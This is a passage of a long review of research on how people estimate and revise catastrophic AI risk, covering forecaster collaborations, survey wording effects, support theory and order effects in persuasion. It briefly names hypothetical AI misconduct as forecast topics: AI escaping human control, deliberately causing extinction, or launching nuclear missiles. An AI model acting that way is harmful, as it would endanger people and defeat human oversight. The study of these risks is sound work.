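The concerned participants trusted the researchers far more than the sceptics did. If at least three of the five researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question would not change their estimates at all. One explained that the researchers seemed to think very differently, so if they could not convince him now, he was not sure he should follow them later. The concerned group gave some weight to superforecasters, but much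 less than to alignment researchers.

This may be a reasonable inference rather than conformity. If a careful forecaster you trust becomes much more worried by 2030, something alarming has probably happened, even if you don't yet know what. Rosenberg et al. think this explanation is more likely than deference to friends and colleagues, but their study could not distinguish between the two.

Either way, such a crux is a disappointing explanation, because it leaves open what would persuade the peers. It could also slow everyone down. If each superforecaster is waiting for the others to become worried, evidence that would convince any one of them alone might not move the group. The sceptics' second most informative question had a similar problem, because it was about whether a panel of top superforecasters in 2030 would be more than 90% confident that a technology capable of causing human extinction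 would exist by 2100.

The question of whether the researchers would become less worried was the worst of all for bringing the groups together. Riley, a concerned participant, put the risk at 30% and would lower that to 15% if the researchers became less worried, but raise it to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic, would stay at 0.0000001% either way. Since both think the researchers probably won't become less worried, the expected result is about 10% more disagreement.

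### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups agreed that powerful AI was probably coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

The two groups disagreed about what effects AI would have, and how soon. The concerned group's median estimate for the year AI would replace humans as the main force deciding the future was 2045. The sceptics' median was 2450, and three of them said it would never happen. Sceptics argued that some important tasks would still need people, much as self-driving cars still struggle with rare situations, and that machines would master physical work long after mental work. They also thought there was about a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with the concerned group's 4%.

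At the suggestion of a participant, the organisers also asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. The list included extinction, the loss of half of the world's population, and a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10, all because of AI. On this question the groups nearly agreed:

| Outcome | Concerned | Sceptics | Concerned figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
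| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |
| Death of more than 60% of people within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 |
| Any of the listed bad outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Any of the listed bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |

The groups expected the danger at different times. The concerned group expected almost all of it before 2100, while the sceptics gave 12% to the following century and 20% to the 800 years after that. But including milder outcomes closed more of the gap than extending the deadline did. In the table, the ratio between the groups falls from 167 to 4.6 with the deadline unchanged.

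The forecasts of 30% and 40% overstate how much the two groups agreed, because the groups were often worried about different events. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would deliberately cause human extinction by 2100, while the sceptics gave 0.02%. The sceptics gave a higher chance than the concerned group, 4% against 2%, that people would misuse AI in ways that made life much worse. Forecasts for the year 3023 also have even less of a track record than forecasts for 2100.

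The two groups may still have disagreed less about priorities than about probabilities. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one sceptic wrote. Another thought that governments should respond in the same way to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die as to a 25% chance, since both were far too high. The study can't confirm this, because its forecasts were about AI and participants did not rank AI against nuclear war or pandemics. If they had divided a budget among the dangers, as the tournament's participants did, the two groups' answers might have been much more alike.

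### Do the two sides reason differently?

Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that much of the disagreement came from broader assumptions about how the world works rather than from views about AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group pointed out that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as many large mammals did after humans reached their continents. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. For sceptics, it was that a species hundreds of thousands of years old will soon disappear, while for concerned participants it was that people will stay safe beside machines much smarter than they are.

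A concerned participant whom the researchers call Teshi described how these starting points affect the arithmetic. Sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities. With five steps at 50% each, the chance of extinction is about 3%. Teshi and others instead listed the things that must go right for humanity to survive, so the same numbers give about a 3% chance of survival and a 97% chance of extinction. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the two groups disagree about which outcome needs a special explanation, and a fact about AI in 2030 may do little to settle that.

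The groups also trusted different kinds of evidence. Sceptics gave little weight to long theoretical arguments and wanted to see AI systems behave dangerously in the real world. The concerned group thought that past cases were a poor guide to something so new. Each side kept offering the kind of evidence that the other distrusted, which helps explain why the discussion had so little effect.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary doubted that this was a difference in worldview. One pointed out that it would count as one only if the concerned group also trusted long arguments on other subjects. If they trusted such arguments only about AI, they might be making an exception for an idea they were attached to. Another suggested that the difference came from the positions themselves. Someone who predicts that the future will resemble the past can cite the past as evidence, while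 someone who predicts a break with it has to offer a theory, whatever kind of argument they normally prefer.

A third reader thought this was no excuse. The reader argued that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, so failing to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that an argument isn't good enough. The reader added that superforecasters had little to lose by admitting a mistake, while people who work on AI safety might be among the most important in history if they are right. This is a serious point, but people who forecast well over short periods may not do so for 2100, and some of the concerned participants had good records too.

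Running the same exercise on another subject would test these explanations. If the same people split in the same way over, say, the long-run effects of gene editing, the difference between them would probably not be specific to one subject. The Forecasting Research Institute lists this kind of comparison among its ideas for future research.

It also raises the possibility that personality matters. The sceptics spent longer on each question, met more deadlines and communicated a lot by email, so they may have been more conscientious. But the organisers had picked the sceptics partly for their good work in a long and tiring tournament, and most of the concerned group by recommendation. People who do well in such a tournament will tend to be conscientious whatever they think about AI.

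### Later collaborations

Researchers have tried other ways of bringing the two sides together since 2023. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is one of the most active participants. In April 2025 he and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. That month the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

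AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* lists debates Kokotajlo held with both Kapoor and Narayanan, and one between Kapoor and Eli Lifland, also of the *AI 2027* team. Kokotajlo also took part in an "anti-debate" on AI regulation with the policy writer Dean Ball. The host, Boeree, had them argue normally, then make the best case for each other's view and attack their own, and finally look for a solution together. This format makes participants work with their opponent's arguments rather than just list them. But Boeree asked for reactions in a forum post, and comments from whoever chooses to reply can't show how many people changed their minds.

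The closest successor to the 22-person study began in July 2025, when the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on automating AI research. In *When AI Builds AI*, their report on the workshop, Newman, Khan and colleagues write that some observers see the growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software.

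Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a joint article with both sides, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published in November 2025. Both teams thought that strong AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, would probably not arrive before 2029. Both also thought AI might beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 and still sometimes fail at a task as simple as booking a flight.

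This supports what Rosenberg and colleagues found about cruxes. People who disagree sharply about the long run can have similar expectations for the next few years, so events in those years may do little to show who is right. It is a weaker test, though, because the teams did not give probabilities for a catastrophe or publish forecasts from before and after their discussions.

Three forecasters did move closer to their opponents between April and November 2025. Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI went from 2028 to 2030, Lifland's from 2031 to 2035, and Larsen's from 2031 to 2033. But they attributed the change to events and to improvements in their own model, much as the concerned forecasters of 2023 had credited politicians rather than the sceptics.

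The two teams may have a better crux than the 22 forecasters had, although it could take longer to settle. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that if people build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the world will not be normal and their framework will have failed or stopped being useful. The *AI 2027* team thinks people will more likely than not build and deploy it by then. Like Alice and Bob, the teams disagree mainly about whether an event will occur, much less about whether it would matter. But Kapoor and Narayanan have not said it would make extinction likely, so even after it happened, the teams could still disagree about the size of the danger.

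In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a middle ground between the two views is hard to find, and that people committed to one worldview struggle to understand another. The joint article did not look for a middle position on the long-run future. Its most lasting result may be a list of actions that both teams support despite their disagreement. They agree that alignment is unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons, and that independent auditors should examine the most advanced models. They also want governments to watch for AI companies secretly automating their own research. According to Asterisk, the teams were still working together on measurements that would show which of their two futures is coming, early enough to matter.

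## How much depends on how the question is put?

After eight weeks of argument, the median sceptic in the adversarial collaboration had moved from 0.10% to 0.12%. The Forecasting Research Institute changed another group's answers by a factor of several hundred thousand just by asking the same people about the same dangers in a different format.

### Two per cent, or one in 30 million

The institute surveyed 912 college graduates online to compare the tournament's participants with the public. When it asked for percentages, the median answers were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both medians fell between the superforecasters' and the experts'. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said he had wondered at first whether the tournament had taught him anything he couldn't have learned from random people on the internet.

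The institute then showed the same people about ten examples of known probabilities, such as a 1 in 2 chance of a coin landing tails, a 1 in 300,000 chance of a person dying from lightning, and about a 1 in 10 million chance of a newborn becoming US president. This time respondents completed the phrase "1 in X". The median estimates were 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

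On the log-odds scale, the AI estimate fell by 13.3, compared with a rise of 0.26 after the Harvard talk. In percentage points, the fall was smaller than the rise. The AI estimate dropped from 2% to almost nothing, or about two points, which is less than a third of the rise at Harvard.

The institute had changed both the format and the examples, and the examples seem to have mattered a good deal. When it repeated the exercise without the lowest examples, several people chose the lowest one that remained. They may have had no number in mind and just meant "very unlikely". Someone who feels the same way but has to write a percentage will probably write 1% or 2%, since people rarely see smaller percentages in daily life. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at perhaps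 15%.

The answer format could have contributed too. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally find "5%" less alarming than "1 in 20". Someone who considers extinction a remote possibility may therefore be comfortable writing 0.1%, but find 1 in 1,000 far too high and write a much larger number after the "1 in".

The estimated risk of extinction was far lower in the second format than in the first, but AI's share of it hardly changed. Going by the medians, AI accounted for 40% of the total in the first format and 50% in the second. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone interested in rankings, but the comparison covers only AI and the total, so it doesn't show whether nuclear war and pandemics would have kept their ranks.

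When Karger gave the interview in 2024, the institute had not tried the second format on experts or superforecasters. Their estimates should be harder to change, since experts on a danger usually have an opinion about it already and superforecasters are used to small probabilities. But the effect on the public was so large that a much weaker one would still matter. A thousandth of that factor would still change the estimates of people in the adversarial collaboration 600-fold, which is more than the 250-fold gap between the sceptics and the concerned group when they started.

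Most of the studies of talks, articles and debates used the same question format before and after, so format alone can't explain the shifts in people's answers. But differences in format can make the levels of those answers hard to compare across studies, and a teacher could unintentionally change how students interpret the numbers. For example, if a lecturer on natural disasters mentions the odds of dying from lightning, some students may realise that 1% is a large probability and lower their estimates for every danger on the next survey. The organisers would then conclude that the course had reassured them.

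### What AI researchers answer

People who publish research on AI also give inconsistent answers. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 of them in the autumn of 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Many answered one of three questions about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Nearly all the researchers also gave probabilities, adding up to 100%, for the possible long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

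| What the researchers estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| The long-run effect is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% | 9% |

The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely, yet its median estimate was twice as high. The same thing happened in the 2022 survey, and in 2023 a gap as large as the one between the two means would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Perhaps the mention of lost control gave researchers a definite story to imagine. Some may also have read the question as assuming that people will be unable to control advanced AI, and estimated only how likely that was to end in extinction.

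The mean in the fourth row, by contrast, is lower than expected. "Extremely bad" is at least as broad as extinction, and the researchers were told to assume that the machines would exist, so the mean should be higher than the others. It may be lower because they also had to assign probability to the good and neutral outcomes listed beside "extremely bad".

Nobody has measured how much of the gap between the 5% in the first row and the Harvard audience's 50% comes from the extra assumption in the Harvard question.

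Wording had an even larger effect on dates. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation, and the forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the dates should be close. But the second group had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had tried to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific jobs may have reminded them of obstacles to automation.

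Even with the definition fixed, the half of the sample that estimated probabilities for given years put a 50% chance that AI could do all tasks 34 years away, while the half that estimated years for given probabilities put it 17 years away. For comparison, the combined forecast moved by 13 years during the year when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. These dates can affect a ranking, because someone comparing dangers over the next 25 years will worry less about a technology she expects in 34 years than one she expects in 17.

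Some changes of wording have no detectable effect. Grace and colleagues gave some respondents a list of examples of AI safety research that also included work on bias, and found no significant difference in how much priority people thought safety research should have.

AI Impacts, which runs the survey, published a reanalysis of the 2023 answers in December 2024 and an explanation of its methods in October 2025, but its blog lists no results from a later round. The best recent evidence comes from a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the panel expected AI to have a larger impact than it had predicted nine months earlier. Such a shift is easier to interpret than a difference between two separate surveys because the panel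 returns to the same people.

One of the same panel's results changed meaning between the question and the report. In 2025 the institute asked experts what share of panellists would say in 2030 that events had most closely followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the institute's report first presented as a probability of rapid progress. The institute restored the original wording after readers objected. An expert certain that progress would be moderate could still have answered 23% if she expected her colleagues to disagree about what they were seeing.

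### Four weeks on AI, one on nuclear war

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published an explanation for many such inconsistencies in 1994. In their support theory, people assign a probability to a description of an event, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some support, s, which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A rather than B is then

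s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

If A consists of two separate possibilities, A₁ and A₂, naming them usually brings more to mind than naming A does:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

In one experiment, people put the probability that a death in the United States was from natural causes at 58% on average. Other participants judged the parts separately and gave 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, which add up to 73%.

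This could easily happen in a course. Suppose a student has already heard of all the scenarios the lecturer will describe and learns nothing new about how likely they are. At first, she gives nuclear war a support of 6, AI 4, and everything else, including no catastrophe, 90. The course then spends a week on each of four AI scenarios: a system that escapes human control, a pathogen that terrorists design with AI, an attack on power grids, and an AI system in a nuclear command that launches the missiles. She gives these separate supports of 3, 2, 2 and 1, or 8 in all. Nuclear war gets one week as a single scenario and stays at 6.

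| | Before the course | After four AI weeks and one nuclear week | If nuclear war also gets four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for nuclear war | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Support for AI | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Support for everything else | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Judged probability of nuclear war | 6% | 5.8% | 9.3% |
| Judged probability of AI catastrophe | 4% | 7.7% | 7.4% |

AI overtakes nuclear war although she has no new evidence about either. In the last column, the lecturer also splits nuclear war into a deliberate attack, a false alarm, a regional war that spreads and a terrorist bomb, and nuclear war ranks above AI again. The ranking also depends on which danger each scenario is filed under. If the lecturer had taught the AI missile launch in the nuclear week of the original course, and its support of 1 had moved with it, the two dangers would have tied at 7.

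The numbers are invented, but the imbalance is common. Anders and the Harvard and BlueDot courses taught students about AI and no other danger. If the organisers had then asked students to compare AI with nuclear war, the students would have been comparing a danger they had studied in detail for weeks with one the question only named. A lecturer could check for the problem by asking half the class for the probability of an AI catastrophe and the other half for the probability of each scenario. If the scenario probabilities add up to much more than the overall probability, the students' estimates depend on how finely the question divides the danger.

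### A list or a blank space

Pollsters also divide risks into categories. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction within a century. In 2023, YouGov had given the British public a list and let people pick up to three.

| Cause | Named it without a list, 2024 | Picked it from a list, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
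| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear war (including other weapons of mass destruction in 2024) | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

People were almost twice as likely to pick AI from YouGov's list as to write it in for Rethink Priorities, even though most picked only about two items from the list and nearly everyone wrote three answers. The gap is wider as a share of all answers, with AI at roughly 8.5% in the YouGov poll and 3% in the Rethink Priorities poll. AI's ranking differs much less, since it trails climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids in both polls. Different people answered in different years, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

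Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI until someone mentions it, or may think of it but worry that naming it would look silly. A list of risks solves both problems, but it can also introduce the idea to someone who has never considered it.

Which risk ranks first in the open poll depends on how analysts group the answers. Climate change leads if nuclear weapons form their own category. But many people wrote only "war", and when Rethink Priorities combined those answers with the nuclear ones, 75% of respondents had named some kind of war or weapon of mass destruction, compared with 65% for climate change and other environmental problems together.

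Splitting a risk into parts can make it look smaller in a vote but larger in a probability estimate. If a pollster replaces "AI" on a list with "AI takeover" and "misuse of AI", the two will share its votes and each may rank lower than AI did. If the pollster asks for the probability of each instead, support theory predicts that the two estimates will add up to more than people would have given AI as a whole.

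People can agree with a statement about a risk they wouldn't have raised themselves. *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) found that about 40% of 273 students agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. When the students described their biggest concerns about generative AI in their own words, only 9 answers were about extinction, compared with 44 about lost jobs. The two results may be consistent, because a person can consider extinction a global priority and still worry more about finding work. But a campaigner could quote only the first result and a sceptic only the second, giving readers different impressions of the same students.

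Open questions are especially risky in a before-and-after survey. Georgiadis had her participants write causes from memory before and after their article. If she had shown them the same list of causes both times instead, the list would have reminded everyone of AI before the first answer, and any later rise would have been better evidence of a change of mind.

### More worried about everything

Rankings also require one risk to fall for another to rise, whereas levels of concern can change independently. In Hoes and Gilardi's randomised experiments, headlines about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophes without making them less concerned about AI's immediate harms.

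But people in these experiments could be very concerned about both kinds of harm without having to choose between them. The table shows how a student might rate four dangers from 1 to 5 at the start and end of a course.

| Danger | Rating before | Rating after | Place before | Place after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 4.2 | 4.4 | 1 | 3 |
| Nuclear war | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Pandemics | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3 | 4 |
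| AI | 3.0 | 4.6 | 4 | 1 |

A student may finish a course more worried about every risk, including climate change, yet rank climate change third instead of first. A teacher who saw only her ranking might conclude that the course had made her care less about the climate, while her ratings alone wouldn't show that she might now give her money to another cause. Budgets, like rankings, require trade-offs, so Hoes and Gilardi's result doesn't settle whether warnings about extinction draw funding or political attention away from present harms. Researchers could test this by showing people the same headlines and then asking them to divide a fixed sum between preventing extinction and addressing present harms.

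### When a new frame is a reason

Some changes in wording change what people are estimating, so not all of these differences are errors. In *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, 395 Americans estimated the chance of human extinction over different periods. The medians were 1% for 50 years, 5% for 100 and 20% for 500. These answers are sensible, since a constant risk of 5% per century adds up to about 23% over five centuries. Likewise, the two sides of the adversarial collaboration were answering a different question when they nearly agreed about the next thousand years.

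A new frame can also give people relevant information even when the facts about the danger haven't changed. The student in the support theory example had already heard of every scenario, but a student who had never imagined that AI could help someone design a pathogen would have learned about a real possibility. She should raise her estimate unless she had already allowed for dangers she couldn't name. Even an option on a poll carries some information, because pollsters don't usually list causes of extinction that nobody takes seriously.

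The examples of low probabilities may have been informative in the same way. In the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez how likely an American was to die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. He told her that the chance for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, and she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. The example gave her something to reason from, since she thought stings probably killed more people than lightning did. Karger doesn't know whether examples improve people's answers on average. Researchers can test this for stings and lightning, but they would have to assume that the results also hold for extinction, which has no record to check against.

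The defence doesn't cover every case. Whatever the facts about AI, human extinction through loss of control of AI can't be more likely than human extinction from AI in any way. The public's two estimates can't both be right either, since 2% is 1 in 50. If the examples taught people how small a probability can be, their answers should stay low when they are asked for percentages again. If the answers go back up to 2%, the examples only changed the range people considered for one reply.

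A course survey could ask for each estimate both as a percentage and as "1 in X", then show students their two answers side by side. A student who had written 2% and 1 in 30 million would have to choose one or give a third number, and explain why. Her explanation would be more useful than either original estimate, particularly if she had to give it again at the end of the term.

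## How much depends on who speaks, and in what order?

Anders taught both of his classes himself, and at Harvard only Soares made the case for AI risk, so nobody can tell how much either audience's shift depended on the speaker. Researchers would have to randomly assign the same arguments to different speakers to measure that, and shuffle the arguments to measure the effect of order. Studies of catastrophic risk that do either are hard to find. Field came fairly close when he randomly gave AI experts one of four texts, but each text had a different author and made a different case, and nobody read more than one. The experts found Stuart Russell's text the most plausible and convincing, but it did not change their views detectably more than the others did.

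The evidence on speakers and order comes almost entirely from other subjects, including medicine, court cases, moral puzzles and British politics. It can't show how much either would affect people's views on human extinction, where most people have heard few arguments and nobody can check the answer.

### Two arguments, two orders

Someone who follows Bayes' rule reaches the same belief whichever of two arguments she hears first, because the shifts in log-odds add up to the same total. In 1992 the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed that people do something else. In their belief-adjustment model, a person treats her current belief as an anchor and moves it after each new piece of evidence:

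new belief = old belief + w × (s − R)

Here s is the strength of the evidence, from −1 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly in favour). R is the point of reference, which is zero for someone who only asks whether the evidence supports the claim. The weight, w, depends on the anchor, which is the old belief. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues explain in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment* that the same contrary evidence reduces a larger anchor more. In a simple version of the model, w is the old belief when the evidence is against the claim, and 1 minus the old belief when it is in favour.

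Suppose a student puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%. She hears a warning with a strength of 0.5 and an objection with a strength of −0.5.

| Order | Start | After the first argument | After the second argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning, then objection | 20% | 20 + 80 × 0.5 = 60% | 60 − 60 × 0.5 = 30% |
| Objection, then warning | 20% | 20 − 20 × 0.5 = 10% | 10 + 90 × 0.5 = 55% |

The same two arguments leave the student at 30% or 55%, depending on which came last. A Bayesian who thought them equally strong would return to 20% both times. In this version of the model, the gap between the two orders equals the product of the arguments' strengths (here 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 points), wherever the student starts. Two opposing arguments of strength 0.2 would leave a gap of four points, and two arguments on the same side would leave none. Order should therefore matter in a debate but not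 in a course where every lecturer warns of the same danger.

The student also ends above 20% in both orders, because a low belief has more room to rise than to fall. If people reason this way, even a perfectly balanced debate would make most newcomers more worried.

*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) tested the model's predictions. When the evidence conflicted, people gave more weight to later items, and more so when the conflicting items were further apart. The effect persisted even after training in the task.

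Researchers have found in very different tasks that people give more weight to the evidence they see last, which is called a recency effect. In *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021), two speakers showed people sticks from a hidden set. One speaker was trying to make the set seem long and the other was trying to make it seem short. People gave more weight to the second speaker's stick, even when both sticks were equally strong evidence. In *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, people watched coloured beads come out of a hidden box and judged which box it was. After eight beads, they were more confident in a box if the evidence for it had come late. Schreiner et al. (2024), in *Time for an update*, showed people the results of a series of invented studies, and the latest result influenced them most.

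A weak argument for a claim can also make people believe it less, which is the oddity that mainly interested Barnett and colleagues. The model can produce this effect if R is above zero, meaning that the listener expected something better. Suppose the student expects an argument of strength 0.3 and hears one of strength 0.1. It falls short by 0.2, so she treats it as evidence against the claim, and her belief drops from 20% to 16%. A famous speaker may raise expectations, so a poor talk by Geoffrey Hinton could harm his case more than the same talk by a stranger would.

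### When the first speaker gains

Donald Campbell, who later wrote the list of threats to validity with Stanley, studied what happens when time passes between the arguments or before the verdict. In 1959 he and Norman Miller rearranged the transcript of a lawsuit over a faulty vaporiser, putting all of the plaintiff's material in one block and all of the defendant's in another. LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects* gives three of the results:

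| Time between the two sides | Time before the judgement | Which side gained |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Neither |
| None | One week | The first |
| One week | None | The last |

When the two sides spoke a week apart, people remembered much more of the second side's arguments, which probably explains why that side gained. The first side's advantage is harder to explain. Perhaps people listen more carefully at the start, which gives the first side a small lead that shows only once the second side's arguments are no longer fresh.

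Both kinds of timing occur in events about catastrophic risk. At the Munk Debate, both sides spoke on the same evening and the organisers collected the final votes by email afterwards, which would favour whichever side spoke first. A course that covered one danger a week and surveyed students at the end of the last class would favour the danger taught last. A ranking makes the subjects of a course compete, even though the lecturers are not opponents like the two sides in a lawsuit, because pandemics can move up only if something else moves down.

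The first row of the table seems to conflict with the belief-adjustment model, under which the last argument should have had the most influence. Hogarth and Einhorn expected this recency effect when people revise their belief after every argument, but thought that people who wait until they have heard a short, simple series may instead anchor on the first item and give the later ones less weight. If so, a teacher who surveys the class after each lecture to find out which one changed the students' minds could create an order effect that a single survey at the end would have avoided.

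### Do experts do better?

The order of conflicting evidence affects even doctors, who routinely combine such evidence in their work. *A quantum probability model of causal reasoning* (2012) describes an experiment in which 315 physicians estimated the chance that a woman had an infection. Their average estimate was 67% when they knew only her complaint. Some then saw her medical history and physical examination, which raised their estimate to 78%, and after that her laboratory results, which lowered it to 51%. Others saw the laboratory results first, which lowered their estimate to 44%, and then the history and examination, which raised it to 59%.

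The two groups ended eight points apart after seeing the same evidence. That is a difference of 0.32 in log-odds, slightly more than the average rise of 0.26 after the Harvard talk. By this rough comparison, an order effect could be as large as the effect of an hour-long event.

In a 2012 study, the order of moral puzzles affected professional philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's, even though philosophers have spent years thinking about the arguments in their field. For the study, *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel, who ran the experiments on meat, and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave philosophers, other academics and people outside universities pairs of puzzles in different orders. In one pair, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. You can save them in one puzzle by diverting it towards one person, and in the other by pushing one person into its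 path. People who considered the push first were more likely to judge the two acts alike. The order also influenced which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

In their 2015 paper *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked some participants to pause and consider other versions of the case before answering, but this did not reduce the effect. Philosophers who said they were experts on these puzzles, or already had a stable opinion about them, were no less susceptible.

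These results suggest that order may affect even a specialist's ranking of catastrophic risks. But a trolley puzzle contains very few facts, so people may have little to go on except a comparison with the previous puzzle. A nuclear specialist who knows how many warheads exist and how past crises ended has more evidence to reason from. The puzzles also resemble consecutive survey questions more than successive lectures, so they are best evidence for an effect of question order. Organisers can easily remove that effect by asking about AI first on half of the forms and last on the other half.

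Schreiner et al. found that people who considered themselves experts on a subject changed their beliefs less when they saw new studies. They may therefore be less swayed by the order of the evidence, but they also learn less from good evidence.

### An enjoyable lecture about nothing

In the best-known experiment on speakers, reported in *The Doctor Fox Lecture* (1973), Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly introduced an actor as Dr Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour. He lectured on game theory in the education of physicians and took questions. The researchers had coached him to be warm and funny while filling the talk with contradictions, invented words and irrelevant references. Three audiences, totalling 55 educators and mental health professionals, saw him live or on film. Most of their ratings were favourable, and nobody reported noticing the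 hoax.

The Dr Fox experiment was too weak to show that charisma can replace content, though people often cite it as proof. No comparison audience heard a lecture with real content, and nobody took a test. The audience knew little about game theory and had heard an impressive introduction, so they had reason to blame themselves if they didn't understand. They could also have truthfully called the talk stimulating without believing any of it.

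Researchers later varied both the lecturer's expressiveness and the amount of content. In *Educational Seduction* (1982), Philip Abrami, Les Leventhal and Raymond Perry combined these experiments and found that expressiveness had a substantial effect on students' ratings but a small one on their test scores. Content showed the opposite pattern. In 2014 Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad showed the original Dr Fox film to new students and added a question about learning. The students enjoyed Dr Fox but did not believe he had taught them anything.

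A competent lecturer with real content can also mislead students about how much they have learned. For *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, published in 2013, Shana Carpenter and colleagues filmed an instructor twice, giving the same short explanation of why calico cats are nearly always female. In one video, she stood upright, looked at the camera and spoke fluently. In the other, she hunched over her notes and read haltingly. Students who saw the fluent version expected to remember much more than those who saw the halting one, but both groups remembered about the same amount when tested.

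Kestin and Soares found that confidence rose along with estimates of the risk at Harvard. But Carpenter's students were also more confident after a fluent explanation, without having learned more, so higher confidence in an organiser's survey is poor evidence of learning. Course evaluations that ask students how much they learned have the same problem. However, Carpenter and colleagues tested memory for an uncontroversial fact about cats, and did not test whether a fluent explanation is more persuasive on a question about which people disagree.

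### What charisma changes

John Antonakis and colleagues have shown that people can learn to be more charismatic. In *Can Charisma Be Taught?* (2011), they trained managers and business students to use techniques such as metaphors, stories, rhetorical questions, expressions of moral conviction and a livelier voice. Forty-one of the students gave a speech, took the training and gave the speech again six weeks later. Independent assessors rated the second version as more charismatic and its speakers as more like leaders. Extra practice may have contributed to the improvement, but a separate experiment, which randomly assigned 34 managers to training or no training, had a similar result.

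In *"Just Words? Just Speeches?"*, Antonakis and other colleagues later hired temporary workers to prepare letters for a charity's fundraising campaign and had an actor give them either a standard speech or a charismatic one. Workers who heard the charismatic speech produced about 17% more, an increase comparable to that from paying them for extra output.

This is good evidence that delivery and rhetoric can change behaviour, but the workers did not have to change their minds. A charismatic lecturer might similarly make students more willing to work on a danger, or give money to reduce it, without changing how probable they think it is. If so, the speaker effect would show up more in priority rankings than in forecasts, and a survey of probabilities alone would miss it. Some of the techniques also convey information, as when a lecturer describes a particular nuclear false alarm because it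 is more vivid than a statistic.

### Who dominates a discussion group?

Most courses include discussions, in which a confident student may influence the others as much as the lecturer does. The usual worry is that men, richer people and the better educated will talk more and persuade everyone else. In *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), Robert Luskin, Gaurav Sood and colleagues looked for this in 21 of Fishkin's deliberative polls. Each small group discussed several issues, which gave them 2,601 combinations of group and issue.

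Researchers checked whether each group's average opinion moved towards the views its socially advantaged members had held at the start. They found no regular or strong movement of this kind. If anything, groups moved very slightly away from those views. Groups also did not routinely become more uniform or more extreme.

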